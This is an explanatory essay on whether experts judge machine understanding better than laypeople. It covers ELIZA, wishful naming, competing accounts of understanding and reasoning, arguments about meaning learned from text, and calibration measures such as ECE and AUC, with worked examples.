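# Do experts and laypeople differ in how well they judge machine understanding?

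## Machines that seem to understand, and the people who judge them

People who use language models often say that the model understood a question, reasoned its way to an answer, or merely imitated someone who could. They also act on these judgements. A lawyer who thinks a model has understood a contract will probably check its summary less closely than one who thinks it has strung likely words together. An *attribution* is any such judgement, whether a person states it or only shows it in behaviour. People over-attribute when they credit a system with more understanding or reasoning ability than it has, and under-attribute when they credit it with less.

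One would expect experts to make fewer of both errors than laypeople, but this is harder to check than it seems. Several quite different groups are called experts, and there is no agreed test of understanding to score their judgments against.

### What a language model is

A large language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Training sets these weights, whereas a programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program. During training, the network receives a passage of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over text that often totals trillions of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026)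 gives the example of Hamlet's "To be or not to", after which a trained model might rate "be" the most likely token. To write, the model adds a likely token to the text, then repeats the process with the longer text.

At this stage the model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on example prompts with good responses, then on people's rankings of its replies. Much of a chatbot's helpfulness and apparent attentiveness comes from this later training.

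People tend to attribute understanding to fluent text because, until recently, only people could give a relevant reply to an arbitrary remark. Descartes thought no machine would ever be able to answer meaningfully whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Language models now do so on almost any topic, and readers interpret their replies using habits formed with people.

It is also hasty to conclude from how a model was trained that it doesn't understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. An example is the argument that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens, and therefore cannot reason. But models are also trained further after learning to predict tokens, and a training objective doesn't fully describe what the resulting system does. How a model was made limits what it can do but seldom settles whether it understands, so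 somebody has to examine the trained model and judge.

### ELIZA and its users

The suspicion that people judge machine understanding badly is sixty years old. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a simple program that held typed conversations in English on a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The program scanned each sentence for keywords, and the largest list Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty. Each keyword came with templates for splitting a sentence into parts and rules for building a reply from them. For example, one template looks for "you" followed later by "me", and splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts. The matching rule inserts the third part, "hate", into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program copies "hate" unchanged, as it would any other word in that position.

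Some keywords took priority over others. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so the program could ask who in particular. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program replied with something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark it had stored.

Weizenbaum had the program play a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client lead. This is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can seem to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption, along with the knowledge and insight the patient then credits to the therapist. He expected the process to reinforce itself. A reply that is hard to interpret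 may even raise the speaker's opinion of the partner, because the speaker invents a cleverer reason for it, until there are too many excuses to sustain that opinion. If this is right, seeing a fluent system make mistakes will not automatically correct users' beliefs about how much it understands.

The evidence behind the account was thin. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many, and he then asked what experimental design would make the observation rigorous. In the best-known story, retold in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, Weizenbaum's secretary tried the program and asked him to leave the room. She had watched the work for a long time and knew that she was typing to a machine. Her request shows that she wanted privacy, but it is weak evidence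 that she thought the program understood her, since few people would want their employer reading over their shoulder. Weizenbaum still drew the stronger conclusion, and wrote in 1976 of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The tendency became known as the *ELIZA effect*. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it as people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols that computers put together (quoted in Dillon, 2019, *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'*). Applying this definition requires knowing how much understanding is warranted. In ELIZA's case, that is fairly easy to judge. Weizenbaum held that the crucial test of understanding is whether one can draw valid conclusions from what one is told, and ELIZA discarded nearly all of its input once it had replied.

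Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research on human-machine conversation and the processes of interpretation and misinterpretation, not as a chatbot. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2026) find in *Inventing ELIZA* that the program was more sophisticated than the simple pattern-matcher people remember. Neither claim makes ELIZA a serious candidate for understanding.

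People disagree about how much understanding they are justified in attributing to a current model, and the answer may also depend on how the model is used. Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that whether a conversation achieves enough understanding depends on its purpose, and that neither people nor machines can reach absolute understanding.

### Wishful names and their authors

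Experts' judgment was questioned almost as early. Weizenbaum opened the ELIZA paper by remarking that programs could dazzle even the most experienced observer until someone explained how they worked. Then the magic "crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and sees the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent.

This amounts to an early hypothesis that people attribute less understanding to a program when they know how it works. For ELIZA, the lower estimate was right. But explaining any program could lower people's estimates in the same way, even if the program did understand something. An expert who gives a low rating to every system whose workings are familiar will be right about ELIZA, but may be no better than a layperson at judging which systems understand more than others.

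Ten years later, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticized researchers themselves for using *wishful mnemonics*. A mnemonic here is a memorable name that a programmer gives to a piece of code. He argued that someone who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes this passage and McDermott's suggestion to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

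The remedy of renaming works on data as well as on procedures. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, reproduces a case in which a program records that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node labelled HAPPINESS to one labelled STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program runs exactly as before but no longer seems to know anything about happiness, because that impression came from the English label.

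Mitchell makes the same complaint about the names of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. By 2021 programs had outscored people on tests with titles such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and news outlets ran headlines announcing that computers had overtaken humans at understanding language. Mitchell objected that the tests covered only narrow versions of the skills named in their titles, and that programs could succeed on many of them through statistical shortcuts.

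The lead researcher on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, remarked that AlphaGo "thought it would win". Mitchell considers the obvious defence that this was shorthand among people who knew better. She answers that the shorthand misleads the public and can shape the experts' own thinking without their noticing. That is plausible, but McDermott and Mitchell support it with telling examples and no measurements.

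Others have seen the same weakness in the field. According to Dillon, Hofstadter thought that the ELIZA effect kept returning within AI research in subtler forms, and that it was inadvertent. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both worries with a more recent example, OpenAI's description of a class of models that "think before they answer". McDermott, however, expected other fields to have equally bad faults.

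A name can also lead people to underestimate a machine. Calling a program "autocomplete" or "pattern matching" assumes a conclusion just as much as saying it "understands" does, so a researcher who took McDermott's advice would have to give up those terms too.

### Four kinds of expert

The dispute over ELIZA shows why it matters what an expert is an expert in. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, thought the program could be useful in mental health care. Weizenbaum, who had written it, later called computerised psychiatry "an obscene idea". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied that using programs as therapists would be moral if it cured people. All three men had relevant knowledge, but whether a program helps patients, what goes on inside it and whether anyone should use it are separate questions.

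Suppose a model recommends a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease. A doctor can use *subject-matter expertise*, knowledge of the relevant field, to judge whether the dose is right and catch errors that a layperson would miss. But this expertise doesn't directly show how the model reached the dose or whether its next one will be right. A doctor may also assume that a model that handles hard cases can handle easy ones, as a colleague could. That assumption doesn't hold for models. Millière and Buckner describe systems that succeed on a benchmark and then fail on trivial variations of its questions.

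An engineer who trains such models may know nothing about kidneys but has *technical expertise*, professional knowledge of how AI systems are built, trained and tested. The engineer knows that the training text may have included the question and its answer, or that a surface pattern in the wording may give the answer away. This knowledge helps the engineer judge how strongly a correct answer supports a claim of understanding. But engineers also use the vocabulary that worried McDermott, and they may have a stake in the outcome. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, researchers who were trying to create intelligent systems were more likely to call the current ones intelligent.

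Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists can clarify what the claim "it understands" implies and offer methods for testing it. In one method from the study of grammar, experimenters give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer "is". Careful controls of this kind could show whether a model that gives a correct dose is relying on more than familiar wording. Experts on minds still disagree, though. Millière and Buckner attribute the split among knowledgeable researchers to background assumptions about meaning and representation, which people often leave unstated and which determine what they count as evidence.

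Another group has no formal training but has used a model every day for months. These users may have learned which requests tend to go wrong and how much rephrasing a request changes the answer. The other three groups can easily lack this knowledge of a particular system. But users learn only from the errors they notice, and a new release can suddenly make their knowledge outdated.

One person can belong to several of these groups, and everyone is a layperson about most things. For example, a kidney specialist who has never read about neural networks is a layperson about the machine, even though they are an expert on the dose.

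### Three possible answers

The simplest possibility is that expertise improves judgement, so that experts are better than laypeople at trusting a model where it succeeds and doubting it where it fails. Another is that expertise makes people slightly more doubtful of everything without improving their judgement overall, so that they credit models with too little understanding instead of too much. The effect may also depend on the kind of judgement. A doctor might be good at spotting a wrong dose but no better than anyone else at predicting which doses the model will get wrong.

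A hypothetical example shows why the first two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A layperson who accepts every answer accepts 20 errors. A sceptical expert who rejects 40 answers more or less at random accepts only about 12 errors, but also rejects about 32 correct answers. A second expert rejects 20 answers, 16 of them wrong, and so accepts 4 errors and rejects 4 correct answers. Both experts accept fewer errors than the layperson, but only the second can tell good answers from bad. In a study that counted only accepted errors, both would appear to have better judgement than the layperson.

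By late 2026 the strongest models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics, and they produce proofs and programs that most specialists cannot check quickly. An expert who has no time to check an answer has to go by the model's past record and by how the answer reads, which ELIZA's users could also judge.

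## What it means to say that a machine understands or reasons

A model's past record and the way its answers read are both evidence about the model. Whether they show that it understands anything depends on what "understands" means, and people use the word in several ways without saying which. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) try to sort out these uses without defending any one of them. They suggest putting every claim about machine understanding in the form "system S understands target T" and saying what S is, what T is and what would count as understanding.

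A claim that a machine understands something needs to specify the system precisely. "Language models understand English" is about a class of systems, including models not yet built, whereas "GPT-4 understands English" is about one trained model with fixed weights. A model that can search the web is a different system, and so is a model together with the person who prompts it. If someone coaches GPT-4 through a logic problem step by step, the pair might understand the problem even though neither would alone.

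Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice, the chatbot looks up the statute, and the tenant concludes that it understands housing law. A researcher who says that language models do not understand law may be thinking of the model without its search tool. Both could be right, because they may be judging different systems. Users often can't tell which system they are using, because some products send each question to one of several models under one name.

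A claim that a model understands something also needs to specify what it understands. A model might correctly explain what a clause in a lease requires and still miss why the landlord insisted on it.

### A table and an equation

Most accounts of understanding are one of two kinds. On an *ability-based account*, understanding something means performing well on the relevant range of tasks, such as answering questions about it or predicting what would happen if it were different. On a *model-based account*, understanding something means having the right internal representation of it, and good performance is only a sign of that representation.

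Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP returns the observed distance from a table with entries for 1 second, 2 seconds and so on. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For 2 seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affects the real observations, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times in the table. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

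Two scientists interpret these results differently. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of understanding, and so credits LOOK-UP with the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and credits EQUATION instead because it represents how distance depends on time, which the table leaves implicit. Both scientists know exactly how the programs work and accept the two scores, so running the test again would not settle their disagreement.

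However, an ability-based account does not always favour the program with the higher score. LOOK-UP has no entry for 1.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 11 metres. Researchers usually care about such new cases, and a Dr Benchmark who counted them could prefer EQUATION too. So some apparent disagreements between the two accounts probably arise because the tests are too narrow. The accounts disagree permanently only when two systems would behave alike in every case, including untried ones.

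Model-based accounts face the difficulty that a system can represent something without using it correctly. Most people would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they constantly misapply it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in their brain. It is also hard to find out what a network represents. Chen and colleagues mention one network that learned from sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and researchers could read the position on the board from its internal states. Another network learned from taxi routes and predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. These errors might go unnoticed on ordinary trips, but one would expect them to cause problems if a road closed.

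Two older thought experiments are arguments against judging understanding by performance. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, following a book of instructions to answer Chinese messages with suitable Chinese replies. The room seems to people outside to understand Chinese, but Searle held that nothing in it does. A defender of the ability-based account can answer that the person is the wrong S, and that the whole room, including the instructions, understands Chinese. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by searching a gigantic store of all possible exchanges for one that matches. It converses as well as anyone, but it does so by LOOK-UP.

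Language models are not literally machines of Block's kind. Millière and Buckner point out that they memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more serious suspicion is that they *interpolate*, doing well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases further away. That would make a model something like LOOK-UP with good guesses between the entries. Tests on unfamiliar cases can check this, at least where someone knows what the training data contained.

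### Does it matter where the ability came from?

Some people would say that understanding also depends on causal history. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that puts photographs of strawberries into class 949. One might say that the class is about strawberries because the people who labelled the training pictures were looking at strawberries. They also describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Conversations with a very similar patient, Alex B., would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but it has never talked with her. Anyone who thinks that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, because its internal state and behaviour would be the same whichever patient it had talked with.

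Others would require subjective experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she knows the word. Chen and colleagues think it plausible that understanding love consists in having an adequate representation of it, and that experience matters because someone may have to feel love to form that representation. There is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine.

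Under either requirement, two systems could give the same answer to every question even though only one of them understands. A system's right and wrong answers therefore cannot show whether someone who says it understands in this sense has judged well.

### Can a system learn meaning from text?

The best-known argument against understanding in language models concerns what they learn from. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, for them, is the relation between expressions and the *communicative intents* that people use them to convey, and understanding is working out the intent from the expression. The argument has three premises:

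- Communicative intents concern something outside language, such as an actual window that somebody wants open.
- A language model, as they use the term, learns only from form.
- Form does not carry enough information to learn how expressions connect to intents.

If all three hold, such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text its developers give it.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, falls back on "Cool idea, great job!",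 which B used to say to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who begs for advice on making a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to say. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They add that A had been reading meaning into the octopus's messages all along, much as Weizenbaum said ELIZA's users did.

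Much of the opposition is to the first premise. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" mean something although nobody can point to one, and text is full of evidence about how such concepts relate. However, Block's version of this theory required the roles to connect perception with action, and a model that only reads and writes text has little of either. Other philosophers accept that words must be connected to things in the world but think a model can get that connection from other speakers. People can refer to Napoleon while knowing almost nothing about him, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to the man himself. A model that learns from those speakers' texts may refer to him in the same way, unless this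 requires an intention to use the name as they did. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) seems right to conclude that the proof is convincing on some mainstream definitions of meaning but not on all.

The second premise no longer describes the leading models, which also learn from people's rankings of their replies and often from images. Bender and Koller allowed for this, and wrote that a system might learn meaning to the extent that such additional data reflects what speakers intend. Their conclusion therefore doesn't apply to current chatbots, and a chatbot that gives sensible advice about the bear doesn't refute it. They also claimed that an octopus without meaning could reply convincingly only by memorising infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That claim is less convincing now that models reply sensibly to messages nobody has sent before.

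For the third premise there is now a mathematical result. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, treat the speaker's intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C as random variables. They write H(M | U) for the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once one has the utterance, and split it into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

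The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even if the listener knew the context. The second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. They then prove that the larger the total, the lower the limit on how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance, and that training cannot raise this limit.

Suppose a builder shouts "Slab!", and half the time this means "bring me a slab" and half the time "look out, a slab is falling". Anyone on the site can see which the builder means. Someone who has only the word has one bit of uncertainty, all of it in the second part, and can guess right at most half the time.

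This supports Bender and Koller on intended meaning, but it would apply equally to a person who had only the word. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a chatbot usually has that. How low the limit is in practice depends on how much of the situation the user has described. Consistent with this, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that language models can learn to emulate meaning in artificial languages where, unlike in natural languages, an expression means the same in every context.

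### "It only predicts the next word"

A second argument, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, starts from what the model does when it runs. It underlies the claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "what is being automated here is not cognition but language". In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call the view that all attributions of mental states to language models are mistaken *deflationism*. (Two of the four work at Google, which makes such models.) They reconstruct one common argument for it roughly as follows. Next-word prediction, or the matrix multiplication that carries it out, fully explains what the model writes. This explanation is incompatible with any explanation in terms of understanding or belief, and it is better because it assumes less.

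Grzankowski and colleagues accept the opening claim but deny that low-level and mental explanations compete. A neuroscientist might explain in terms of nerve impulses why someone reached for a glass of water, and the person would still have been thirsty. A deflationist has to say why a low-level explanation rules out a mental one in machines but not in people. Shevlin, one of those colleagues, makes the same point in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr held that one can describe an information-processing system by its goal, its procedure or its physical parts, and that all three descriptions can be true together.

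Predicting the next word involves many different tasks. Correctly continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means completing a logical argument. A model might do this by rote, but we can't tell whether it does from its training objective alone. Even *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), which warns against crediting models with capacities they lack, grants that a great many tasks that demand intelligence in people reduce to next-word prediction.

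They also reject the claim that the deflationary explanation is better. It assumes less, but it would have fitted any output. "It multiplies matrices" is true of a model whether it solves a puzzle or fails. By contrast, the hypothesis that a model keeps track of what the characters in a story believe predicts success on new stories, and it can turn out to be false. This seems the more damaging reply, since an explanation that fits any output is little help to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

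Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue against the assumption that a simple objective must produce simple processing. Evolution "optimises" for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. They also cite a study in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, traced its internal activity, and found that it first arrived at Texas and from there at Austin. This is the kind of short chain that deflationists doubt, though the tracing method works only for some types of prompt. Keller and Eisenmann also object to treating cognition as all or nothing, so that one striking failure proves its absence. They are right that abilities come in degrees, but that does not establish how much of an ability a given model has.

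The deflationary argument is much stronger when applied to what models say about their own feelings. Human writing is full of reports of joy and pain, so a model trained on it will produce such reports whether or not it feels anything. Shevlin accepts that in this case the training history competes with an explanation in terms of mental states, as do Grzankowski and colleagues.

None of these replies shows that any model understands. But Grzankowski and colleagues cautiously argue that it can be legitimate to credit models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, though they think attributing consciousness calls for much more care. They also treat the public's widespread habit of attributing mental states to models as evidence, but evidence that further findings could overturn. This habit is chiefly evidence about what words like "belief" mean, on which ordinary speakers have some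 authority, and not about whether a particular model will get a drug dose right.

### Understanding as a useful description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute mental states to something without first examining its machinery. To take what he called the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what such an agent would do. For example, someone playing against a chess program does better to assume that it wants to protect its queen than to study its circuits. On this view, as Grzankowski and colleagues summarise it, an attribution is justified if it leads to good predictions. The same argument would justify attributing aims and opinions to ChatGPT, because treating it as a helpful assistant that has them is an effective way to anticipate its replies.

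One objection to Dennett's view is that it makes beliefs too easy to have, since even a chess program or a very simple chatbot would have them. A follower of Dennett can accept this and reply that attributing more complex beliefs is useful only for more complex systems.

A harder objection is that a description can be useful without being true. Readers can predict what characters in novels will do without thinking that the characters have minds, and some researchers recommend treating chatbots the same way, as playing a role. But Shevlin argues that predictions about a fictional character succeed because a real author or actor, who has a mind, decides how the character behaves. If there is no mind behind the chatbot, something else has to explain why the predictions come true. The explanation may lie with the people who wrote the training text. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models,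 which drifted between voices, but less plausible for today's assistants, which have stable personalities.

The stance can also produce wrong predictions. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small vending business in its offices. Claudius announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who took this as a sincere intention and expected the delivery would have been wrong, because Claudius had no body. Users therefore have to know which attributions to trust, and it is not obvious whether the people who build a system or the people who talk to it all day learn this better.

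Shevlin's distinction between *shallow* and *deep* mental concepts helps explain why people accept some attributions more easily than others. A shallow concept, which belief may be, applies to anything that behaves in the right way, whatever its mechanism. A deep concept, such as nausea, requires a particular mechanism, so a machine without a body is a poor candidate for it. Understanding is shallow on an ability-based account and deep on a model-based one, which may be why people disagree much more about whether machines understand than about whether they calculate.

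### Three things people call reasoning

"Reasoning" is also ambiguous. Suppose someone asks a model what 12 pens cost at three for £2. The model writes that 12 divided by 3 is 4 and that 4 times £2 is £8, then answers £8. A person who says the model reasoned could mean at least three things.

People who say that a machine reasons could mean that its steps are valid, so that each follows from what came before. Validity is a property of the text, so anyone who knows the subject can check it without knowing anything about the model. Models do well by this standard. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students that requires full proofs.

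They could mean that the model has a method that *generalises*, and would also work for 300 pens, or for a customer who wants 13 from a shop that sells only packs of three. One correct solution can't show this, because the model may have been trained on the same problem. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models gave this answer even when the user changed the story so that the mother had died in the crash.

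A single failure is weak evidence that a model only repeats what it has read, though some people have taken one as proof. People make similar slips. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Failures can also have causes that have little to do with reasoning. Models had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word as a few chunks of text rather than as separate letters. A pattern of failures on slightly altered problems is much stronger evidence.

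Finally, they could mean that the written steps *cause* the answer. To test this, one could change the model's "4" to "5" and let it continue. If it now answers £10, it was using what it had written. If it still answers £8, the written steps did not produce the answer. Millière and Buckner note that a person working through a proof on paper uses each line to get to the next, but that a model need not use its reasoning trace this way.

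A model can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others. It might reproduce a valid proof from memory and fail on the next problem, or solve every variant by a reliable internal method while writing down steps that it never uses. The checks also require different knowledge. A mathematician can quickly judge the proof, but would need many trials to test whether the method generalises, and access to the model's intermediate text to test whether the steps matter. Some philosophers also require that a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion. On that view, whether a model reasons depends on whether it can take anything to be true, which is part of the dispute about belief.

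### Disagreement without a disputed fact

Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4 can score within the top 10% on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify. A layperson who hears this may say that GPT-4 understands the law, while a legal scholar may say that it does not, because it has never advised a client. If they agree about the score and about which cases the model would get wrong, they differ only over what "understands" requires, and neither has attributed too much or too little understanding to the model by their own definition. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra found such questions uninteresting and compared them to asking whether submarines can swim.

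Shevlin largely agrees with Dijkstra, but adds that people who ask whether an AI companion understands them may not be satisfied with a technical report on its training. The choice of definition can also affect whether a regulator allows an AI therapist to treat anxiety, since the regulator could require good test results or something more like fellow feeling.

Two people can also agree that a model understands a contract but mean different things by "understands". One may expect the model to notice a missing clause, while the other expects only a readable summary, so they would rely on it quite differently. Finding out whether two people really disagree about a model requires asking them what they expect it to get right.

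## What it means for such a judgement to be calibrated

Once people have said what they expect a model to get right, someone can check whether it does. Meteorologists check rain forecasts in the same way. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance, and so on. The check works because everyone can agree afterwards whether it rained.

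If a person is "70% sure that this model understands contract law", there may be nothing to check that number against. Nobody can count how many of the models the person rated at 70% turned out to understand, because there is no agreed test. How close anyone can get to such a count depends on what the person means by "understands".

### Which claims can anyone check?

On an ability-based account, the claim that a model understands something amounts to many predictions. Someone who thinks the model understands leases expects it to notice a missing clause and to work out what happens if the tenant pays late. A researcher can write a hundred such tasks, ask the person how likely the model is to succeed at each, and compare the answers with the model's results. The researcher can score the person's judgement this way even if the two never agree on what understanding is.

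Vaguer claims, such as "it reasons well", need more preparation. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scoring guides that rate how much a question demands of, for example, logical reasoning or a branch of knowledge. They applied the guides to 16,108 test questions and used the results to rate the abilities of 15 models on the same scales. Suppose a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is predicted to fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model has only 2. Predictions based on these ratings were better than the alternatives they tried, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. An overall test score is much less useful for predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1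 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics contest, but nobody can tell from that figure which of two problems it will solve, even if one is very easy and the other very hard.

A calibration score holds only for the tasks used to compute it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' own confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who had learned from daily use that a chatbot is right four times in five might look overconfident in such a study, even if they had judged the chatbot correctly on the tasks they use it for.

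Model-based claims are harder to score because they concern what is inside the network. Researchers often look for a representation with a *probe*, a small program trained to read some quantity from the network's internal activity. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a model tracks a patient's kidney function while working out a dose. A probe that recovers kidney function from the model's activity would support the claim but not settle it.

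*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) illustrates the problem with an artificial two-stage task. The first stage computes five sums from a board of records, and the second uses them. A probe could read the sums from a network even when nothing showed that the network computed them exactly. A network could also compute the sums without passing them on to its final prediction, or lose them during further training. Even when exact sums did reach the prediction, some failures remained. Saying that a network "has the sums" therefore makes several claims, each of which needs its own test.

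A researcher can score a forecast of what a particular probe will find if everyone agrees in advance which results would confirm it. Chen and colleagues warn that these techniques apply only under limited conditions and can be unreliable, so a forecast may be scored against a wrong result. Even a person who forecasts every probe result correctly may be wrong about whether those results add up to understanding.

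Calibration is harder to assess for claims about a model's experience, because nobody has an accepted way to measure that experience. If one person puts the chance that a chatbot feels grief at 5% and another puts it at 95%, no observation available today would show which of them is better calibrated.

### Four judges of the same model

For predictions that someone can check, researchers use several measures, and these can rank the same people differently. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, one sorts a person's N judgements into groups with similar stated confidence. For each group k, which contains nₖ judgements, one takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of tasks at which the model succeeded. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of the groups:

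ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

A perfect score is 0. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so it helps to report the *signed bias* as well:

bias = mean confidence − overall accuracy

A positive bias means that the person expects too much of the model, and a negative bias means that they expect too little.

Neither number shows whether the person can tell the tasks that the model will get right from those it will get wrong. The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures this. Let c₁ be the person's confidence on a randomly chosen task at which the model succeeded, and c₀ their confidence on a randomly chosen task at which it failed. Then, with P standing for probability:

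AUC = P(c₁ > c₀) + ½ P(c₁ = c₀)

Someone who is always more confident about the successes than about the failures scores 1. Ties count as half, so someone who gives the same number every time scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Suppose a model succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks, and four people judge its chances on each task beforehand.

| Judge | Stated confidence | ECE | Signed bias | AUC |
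|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every task | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 50% on every task | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on 50 tasks, of which 45 succeed; 50% on the rest, of which 25 succeed | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| D | 70% and 30% on the same two groups of tasks | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.74 |

The AUC for C comes from pairing each of the 70 successes with each of the 30 failures, which makes 2,100 pairs. C was more confident about the success in 1,125 pairs (45 × 25), equally confident about both tasks in 850, and more confident about the failure in 125. Counting each tie as half gives (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. D has the same AUC because D puts the tasks in the same order.

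B's estimates are as far from the truth as A's, but in the opposite direction, and B is no better at predicting which tasks will fail. D is a much better judge than B, although they have the same ECE and bias. D could become as good as C by adding 20 points to every estimate. If B did that, B would say 70% every time and have a perfect ECE, but still couldn't tell which tasks were likely to fail.

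These differences matter once people act on their judgements. Suppose each judge uses the model only where they think it has at least a 60% chance of success. A uses it for everything and gets 30 failures. B never uses it and loses 70 successes. C and D both use it for the same 50 tasks and get 5 failures. If the stakes rise and the threshold becomes 80%, C still uses the model for those 50 tasks. D's pessimism, which made no difference at 60%, now leads D to stop using the model altogether and lose 45 successes.

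ECE also needs a lot of data. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of succeeding at each of ten tasks, and a person correctly predicts 70% for each. The model might still succeed at six or eight of them, and chance alone would produce an average gap of about 11 percentage points between the prediction and the observed success rate. A small study can therefore make a perfectly calibrated person look miscalibrated. A survey that asks whether a chatbot understands, with answers from "not at all" to "completely", yields none of these numbers, because it doesn't record what respondents expect the chatbot to do.

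### What people infer from one answer

Most people decide what to use a model for by trying it on a few tasks and extrapolating. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people do this. Its *human generalization function* describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

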